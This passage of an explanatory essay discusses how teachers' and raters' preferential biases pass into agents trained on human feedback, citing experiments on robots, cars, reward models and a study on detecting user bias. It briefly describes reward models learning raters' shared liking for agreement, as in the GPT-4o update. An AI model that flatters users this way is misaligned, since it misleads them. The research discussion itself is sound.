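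People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the first group would be more cautious than one from the second about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis included only choices that people made with extremely high confidence.

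A crash video might also make people wary of fast driving in general, whatever they think of the car. After the videos, participants wrote about the skills the car still needed, and those who had seen the crashes expressed more concern about its abilities. This supports the explanation based on beliefs but doesn't rule out general caution. Raters who distrust a chatbot might similarly prefer cautious answers, but the experiment didn't test this.

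### Many raters instead of one teacher

Raters of language models usually judge a batch of finished answers and don't see what the model learns from their choices, whereas a person teaching a robot can see it going in circles and stop praising it for that. Developers can collect another batch after training, and Hahm and colleagues tried this over five rounds. The newly trained models mentioned "AI" in almost every answer, so in most new pairs both answers contained the word and it gave neither an advantage. The share of pairs in which only the better answer mentioned "AI" fell from 41.21% to 16.88%. By the fifth round, the bias was growing much more slowly, but the quality of the answers was also improving more slowly.

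Raters with opposite tastes can offset each other, just as a teacher who starts with the cup can offset one who starts with the plate. If half the raters choose lists over prose 90% of the time and the other half do so 10% of the time, a reward model trained on their pooled choices learns no preference for lists. But averaging doesn't remove tastes that raters share, such as a liking for agreement. If all the raters choose lists 60% of the time, collecting more comparisons won't remove the preference.

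Even individual tastes cancel out only if other raters have opposite ones. If 5% of raters always choose lists and the rest don't care, lists win 52.5% of the comparisons. With β at 10, a model that used lists in half its answers would then use them in about 73%. Hahm and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling strengthened the "AI" bias when only 5% of the comparisons paired a better answer that mentioned "AI" with a worse one that didn't.

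Averaging also ignores real differences between users. In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality couldn't suit them all. It planned to let users choose between several personalities and give real-time feedback to influence their conversations. A chatbot that learned from only one user's feedback would be much like a robot with one teacher, because no other raters would cancel out that person's tastes.

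## Telling a teacher's bias from what the teacher wants

A chatbot that learns one user's taste for lists may be doing exactly what that user wants. Suppose, similarly, that a self-driving car learns which route to take home only from its owner's scores, and she always scores the coast road higher than the motorway. She may want to see the sea, or she may wrongly believe that the coast road is quicker. Either way, the car gets the same scores and learns the same route, so the scores alone don't show whether it has learned her preference or her mistake.

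### Two views of what feedback is for

One can treat feedback as a means to a good task score, defined without reference to the teacher. If the task is to get home quickly, and the owner's feedback teaches the car to take a coast road that adds ten minutes, she has made the car worse at the task and her preferential bias is a fault. Knox and Stone took this view when they let the task reward alone define good behaviour.

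One can also treat feedback as the definition of the task. On this view, the car that takes the coast road has learned the task correctly, and an engineer who tries to correct it introduces an error. Metz and colleagues note that a true reward function may not exist when people can judge the result only by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences, such as aesthetic ones.

The case for an independent score is strongest when other people bear the consequences, or when a company hires teachers to pass on a skill rather than a taste. But a designer has to write that score, and may replace the owner's preference with their own. For example, a reward of −1 per minute reflects the designer's opinion that only time matters.

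The view that feedback defines the task leaves no room for a teacher's mistakes. If the owner wants to be home early but misjudges which of the two roads is faster, she will give the slower one higher scores. A more workable version treats feedback as evidence of what she would want if she knew the facts. This allows for error without an outside score, but the agent then has to distinguish what she wants from what she is mistaken about.

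Many tasks mix the two. Metz and colleagues suggest that a household robot might have to avoid damaging objects whatever its owners say, while where it should shelve a book depends on the people who live there, and they may disagree. A preference about shelves is then a fault only if it leads to damage or overrides someone else's equally valid wish.

### Why the scores may not settle it

Suppose the owner's scores average 0.8 for the coast road and 0.2 for the motorway. If each score is the sum of an informed wish and a bias, very different combinations of the two could produce these averages.

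| Explanation | Wish (coast, motorway) | Bias (coast, motorway) |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the coast road | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |
| She has no preference but scores from habit | 0.5, 0.5 | +0.3, −0.3 |
| She wants the quicker motorway but misjudges the times | 0.2, 0.8 | +0.6, −0.6 |

Every row adds up to the same two scores. More feedback helps the car estimate those scores more accurately, but it doesn't show how to divide them between the teacher's wish and the teacher's bias. Any wish fits the scores if the bias makes up the difference.

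Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the simplest one is nearly always that the teacher has no bias. That explanation requires one set of numbers instead of two. A car that followed this rule would treat every owner as unbiased, including the one who has misjudged the times.

An agent can separate a teacher's bias from what the teacher wants in the scores only with further information or assumptions about how people err. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, criticise the usual assumption that people make random errors but have no bias. They report that attempts to learn people's biases from data have had mixed results, and that current methods perform much worse when their assumptions about people are wrong.

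### What an observer can learn about a biased user

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about people who choose for themselves. In their model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown success rates, while an observer, such as an AI assistant, sees the choices but not the results. The bias is in how the user perceives results, so applying the model to a teacher who scores an agent requires interpretation.

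The car's owner might instead drive herself, picking a road each day and counting a trip as a success if she arrives on time. She holds a belief about each road's success rate and updates it after every trip. To choose a road, she randomly draws one success rate for each from her current beliefs and takes the road with the highest draw. This method is called *Thompson sampling*.

A user with a *static* bias misperceives results in the same way every time. She recognises a success with probability *u* and mistakes a failure for a success with probability *v*. If an option's true success rate is μ, the rate she perceives is

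$$\nu=u\mu+v(1-\mu)$$

With *u* at 0.75 and *v* at 0.15, an option that succeeds 60% of the time seems to a biased user to succeed 51% of the time. An unbiased user whose option succeeds 51% of the time is just as likely to see a success. If the two users start with the same beliefs, they will make each choice with the same probability, however long the observer watches. Biechy and colleagues conclude that no method that uses only choices can do better than guessing.

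The equivalence holds even for a user who ranks the options in reverse. With *u* at 0.3 and *v* at 0.8, the best option seems the worst to her, but her choices still match those of an unbiased user in a world where the success rates really are reversed. In simulations with six settings, a trained classifier was correct about half the time, as the proof implies.

The proof depends on the observer not knowing the true success rates. When Biechy and colleagues let a simulated observer see the rewards, it could tell biased users from unbiased ones. In the example of the two roads, an observer could tell a bias from a preference by timing trips on each road.

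They also study *confirmation bias*, in which a user becomes more likely to mistake a failure for a success the more she believes in an option. Such a user can get stuck with a poor option permanently. In one simulation, 4,000 users began by favouring an option that succeeded 50% of the time, although another succeeded 80% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, 1,824 of them were stuck with the 50% option. It is still an open question whether an observer could detect this bias from a user's choices alone.

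An observer who can intervene has a way to detect it. The observer makes the favoured option fail *m* times in a row and watches what the user does next. Suppose her initial belief amounts to having seen *A* successes and *B* failures. An unbiased user's estimate of the success rate, and that of a biased user who takes every failure for a success, then become

$$\text{unbiased: }\frac{A}{A+B+m}\qquad\qquad\text{biased: }\frac{A+m}{A+B+m}$$

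With *A* at 5 and *B* at 1, both users start with an estimate of 0.83. After 16 failures, the unbiased user's estimate has fallen to 0.23 and she will probably try something else, while the biased user's has risen to 0.95. In the simulations, the observer could reliably tell the two types apart after 16 rounds if it could force the user to keep choosing the option, and after 27 rounds if it could only make the option fail whenever the user picked it.

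The bias in that simulation was extreme. With the published settings, a biased user would initially recognise only about one failure in 3,600. The test also worked for weaker biases, up to a point, but it can be useless against a static bias. If *v* is 0, a biased user never mistakes a failure for a success, so she sees forced failures just as an unbiased user would.

This limitation matters for preferential bias because a steady fondness for one road needn't grow with the owner's confidence, so it seems closer to a static bias than to confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues apply the same *u* and *v* to every option, whereas a preference would need different values for each road. But their proof seems to apply there too, since it only requires each option's perceived success rate to stay fixed.

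Biechy and colleagues don't recommend using the test on real people in its current form. Sixteen failures in a row would drive most users away, and they say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Their guarantees also hold only for people who fit the model, and real choices may reflect habits, attitudes to risk or changing goals.

An honest version for teachers would change the circumstances openly. The car could show its owner the actual travel times and see whether her scores change, or compare her scores in daylight and after dark. If she stops favouring the coast road after seeing the times, she had probably made a mistake. If she stops only after dark, she probably wanted the view. If her scores stay the same in both cases, she may be scoring from habit, or she may have a reason nobody has thought of, such as a dislike of lorries.

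### Known scores and simulated teachers

When an independent task score exists, researchers can measure a teacher's preference by comparing the teacher's feedback on a set of examples with their known scores. Matched pairs, such as two equally good deliveries by different routes, are the most useful examples because the teacher's general generosity cancels out when the feedback on one is subtracted from the feedback on the other.

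Suppose a teacher gives one route an average score of 0.7 and the other 0.3, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.4. Over 20 pairs, the average difference of 0.4 would have a standard error of about 0.13, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. Metz and colleagues suggest applying such estimates to the person's later feedback. This would work only while the preference stayed the same, and it would be a mistake if the agent should learn that preference.

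Researchers don't have to separate a simulated teacher's bias from what the teacher wants, because they program both. Bignold and colleagues divide work with simulated teachers into three phases. Researchers first build a model of the teacher, with settings for characteristics such as accuracy. They then build the agent and decide how it will use the advice. Finally, they train the agent with different versions of the teacher and compare the results. The teacher can follow fixed rules, choose its responses with probabilities taken from observations of people, or vary randomly over time.

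They demonstrated the method on the mountain-car task. The simulated teacher approved when the car accelerated in the direction it was already moving and disapproved when it accelerated the other way. They varied how often the advice was correct and how often it was available, each from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, which gave 36 teachers. Each teacher took part in 100 experiments of 100 episodes, far more than human volunteers could manage.

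A small amount of mostly accurate advice helped the agent a great deal, and additional advice helped less and less. Performance fell quickly as the advice became less accurate, with the largest drop at 40% accuracy, where the teacher was wrong more often than right. The teacher's errors were random and did not reflect a preference for a strategy, so the experiment did not test preferential bias.

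Bignold and colleagues suggest how to simulate a teacher who prefers one of several equivalent routes through a task. A program that has already learned the task could serve as the teacher, after the researcher raises its value estimates for one route. By varying the size of the increase, researchers could find out how strong a preference has to be before a given learning rule passes it on, but not how strong people's preferences are. Lindner and El-Assady similarly criticize B-Pref, a benchmark that simulates irrational teachers, because its designers did not base the irrationalities on human data or research into cognitive biases.

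### Crossing every agent with every teacher

Researchers who work with human teachers can compare every agent with every teacher, not only with its own. If *S*₁₂ is the similarity between agent 1 and teacher 2, the comparison for two pairs is

$$D=\frac{(S_{11}+S_{22})-(S_{12}+S_{21})}{2}$$

An agent that plays in a very ordinary way may resemble both teachers, but this raises one term on each side and cancels out. The effect of a teacher whom every agent resembles cancels out in the same way. *D* is positive only if the agents resemble their own teachers more than each other's.

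Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, with emails from the Enron corporation. They trained five small language models, each on one person's emails, to write style rules for a larger model. They then had each of the five produce emails for all five senders and measured how similar the results were to the real ones. Each model tended to match the sender whose emails it was trained on most closely.

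The similarity measure was semantic, so some of the match could reflect what the senders wrote about rather than how they wrote. Shashidhar and colleagues gave the models a summary of each email's content, which should reduce this problem, and they report that human judgments of a random sample agreed with the measure. The study also had only five senders. Five agents can be paired with five people in 120 ways, so even a perfect set of matches would happen by chance 1 time in 120.

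The models learned from demonstrations, in the form of the senders' own writing. To test feedback, researchers would have to record how each teacher does the task, have the teachers train an agent only by scoring it, and then make the same comparison. They would also need to measure how similar two ways of playing are. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) proposes a general measure for video games, based on sorting a game's situations into discrete states. Researchers could then compare what the teacher and the agent tend to do in the same state.

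### An experiment that would test the transfer

Crossing shows whether agents resemble their teachers, but teachers who prefer different strategies may differ in other ways too, such as skill or patience. Random assignment would deal with this. The earlier studies of transfer either gave the learner something other than scores or didn't compare strategies, so a decisive experiment would have to do both. A delivery robot in a simulated town could serve as the learner, with two mirror-image routes round a lake, one to the north and one to the south. The procedure could go like this:

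1. Show all the teachers both routes, so that nobody marks one down out of ignorance. Then assign each teacher at random to practise one route until they can drive it well.
2. Give each teacher a new robot that has no preference for either route. The teacher scores the robot's actions, without demonstrating anything or choosing where it starts. The instructions ask for scores for good deliveries and don't mention routes, because telling people to teach their own route would only test whether they follow instructions.
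3. Give other robots the same amount of extra training on the task reward alone.
4. Test every robot without its teacher, from starting points that favour neither route, and record which way it goes.

The main result is the difference in how often robots go north between those whose teachers practised the northern route and those whose teachers practised the southern one. An unnoticed advantage of one route would affect both groups equally. The robots without a teacher would show what extra training does by itself, which Ford's before-and-after comparison could not show. Many of them would probably settle on one route by chance, so a single robot that always goes north is very little evidence of a teacher's bias.

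The experiment would need more people than most studies in this field have had. Suppose each robot settles on one route, and 70% of the robots with northern teachers go north compared with 30% of the others. About 24 teachers per group would then give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the shares were 60% and 40%, the same chance would require about 97 teachers per group.

The teachers' scores would help explain the result. If teachers score their own route higher but the robots show no preference, then probably either the learning rule filtered out the teachers' preference or the preference was too weak to affect the robots. If the teachers score both routes equally, learning a strategy does not by itself make people favour it in their feedback.

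One complication is that a robot's early choices affect which actions its teacher scores. Researchers could avoid this by having all the teachers score the same recorded deliveries, half by each route, and training new robots on those scores. The teaching would be less natural, though, because the teachers could no longer watch the robot respond.

Even a clear difference between the groups would not show whether the robots had learned the teachers' biases or what the teachers wanted, because practice may have made people really like their route. To find out, the researchers could show each teacher both routes after the session, with their identical delivery times, and ask whether it matters which one the robot takes. A teacher who says no but gave one route higher scores was biased by their own standard.

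### Remedies and their costs

The evidence for remedies against preferential bias is mostly indirect. Starting the agent in varied situations and letting it ask questions can help whether the teacher's preferences are treated as bias or as what the teacher wants, because both give the agent more information about what the teacher means. Using several teachers or keeping a task reward makes sense mainly when the task has a standard beyond one person's wishes.

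Varying the starting situations keeps coincidences, such as a cup that always stands on the left, from looking like part of the task. If a designer places the cup on either side at random, the chance that it is on the left in all of the first seven lessons is 1 in 128. This takes extra preparation, since someone has to keep rearranging a real table. Varying the situations also doesn't correct for a teacher who gives the plate a lower score wherever it stands.

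An agent can also ask about options it hasn't tried. If the car has never taken the motorway, the owner may dislike it or it may never have come up, and the car can ask her which. Asking "Which road is better?" forces her to choose even if she hardly cares, while "Would the motorway also be all right?" lets her accept both. Neither question reveals whether she has her facts right, so the car might have to include the travel times in its question.

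Questions take up the teacher's time, and the number of possible comparisons grows faster than the number of options, with 45 pairs for 10 options. Asking only where the agent is uncertain would save time but could strengthen the teacher's preferences.

With several teachers, opposite preferences tend to cancel. If people's preferences average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average preference of 16 teachers typically differs from zero by about 0.05. A greedy agent would still follow that small average preference unless the designer programmed it to treat small differences as ties. Metz and colleagues note that combining sources of feedback can correct individual sources' biases, but disagreement between sources adds variance, so the agent may need more feedback in total.

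Keeping a task reward gives the agent a reason to reject a worse strategy, provided the teacher's scores don't carry too much weight. In the mountain-car experiment, those scores could cancel the task reward, because the simulated teacher's +1 or −1 was added to a task reward of −1 per step. If the teacher was always wrong, a good move would earn −2 and a bad one 0, so the agent could stay in the valley for ever without penalty. Bignold and colleagues attribute much of the damage from bad advice to the agent's inability to tell the two rewards apart.

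Action biasing keeps the two separate, but someone still has to write the task reward. For a drive along the coast, that person would have to decide how many extra minutes of driving a view of the sea is worth.
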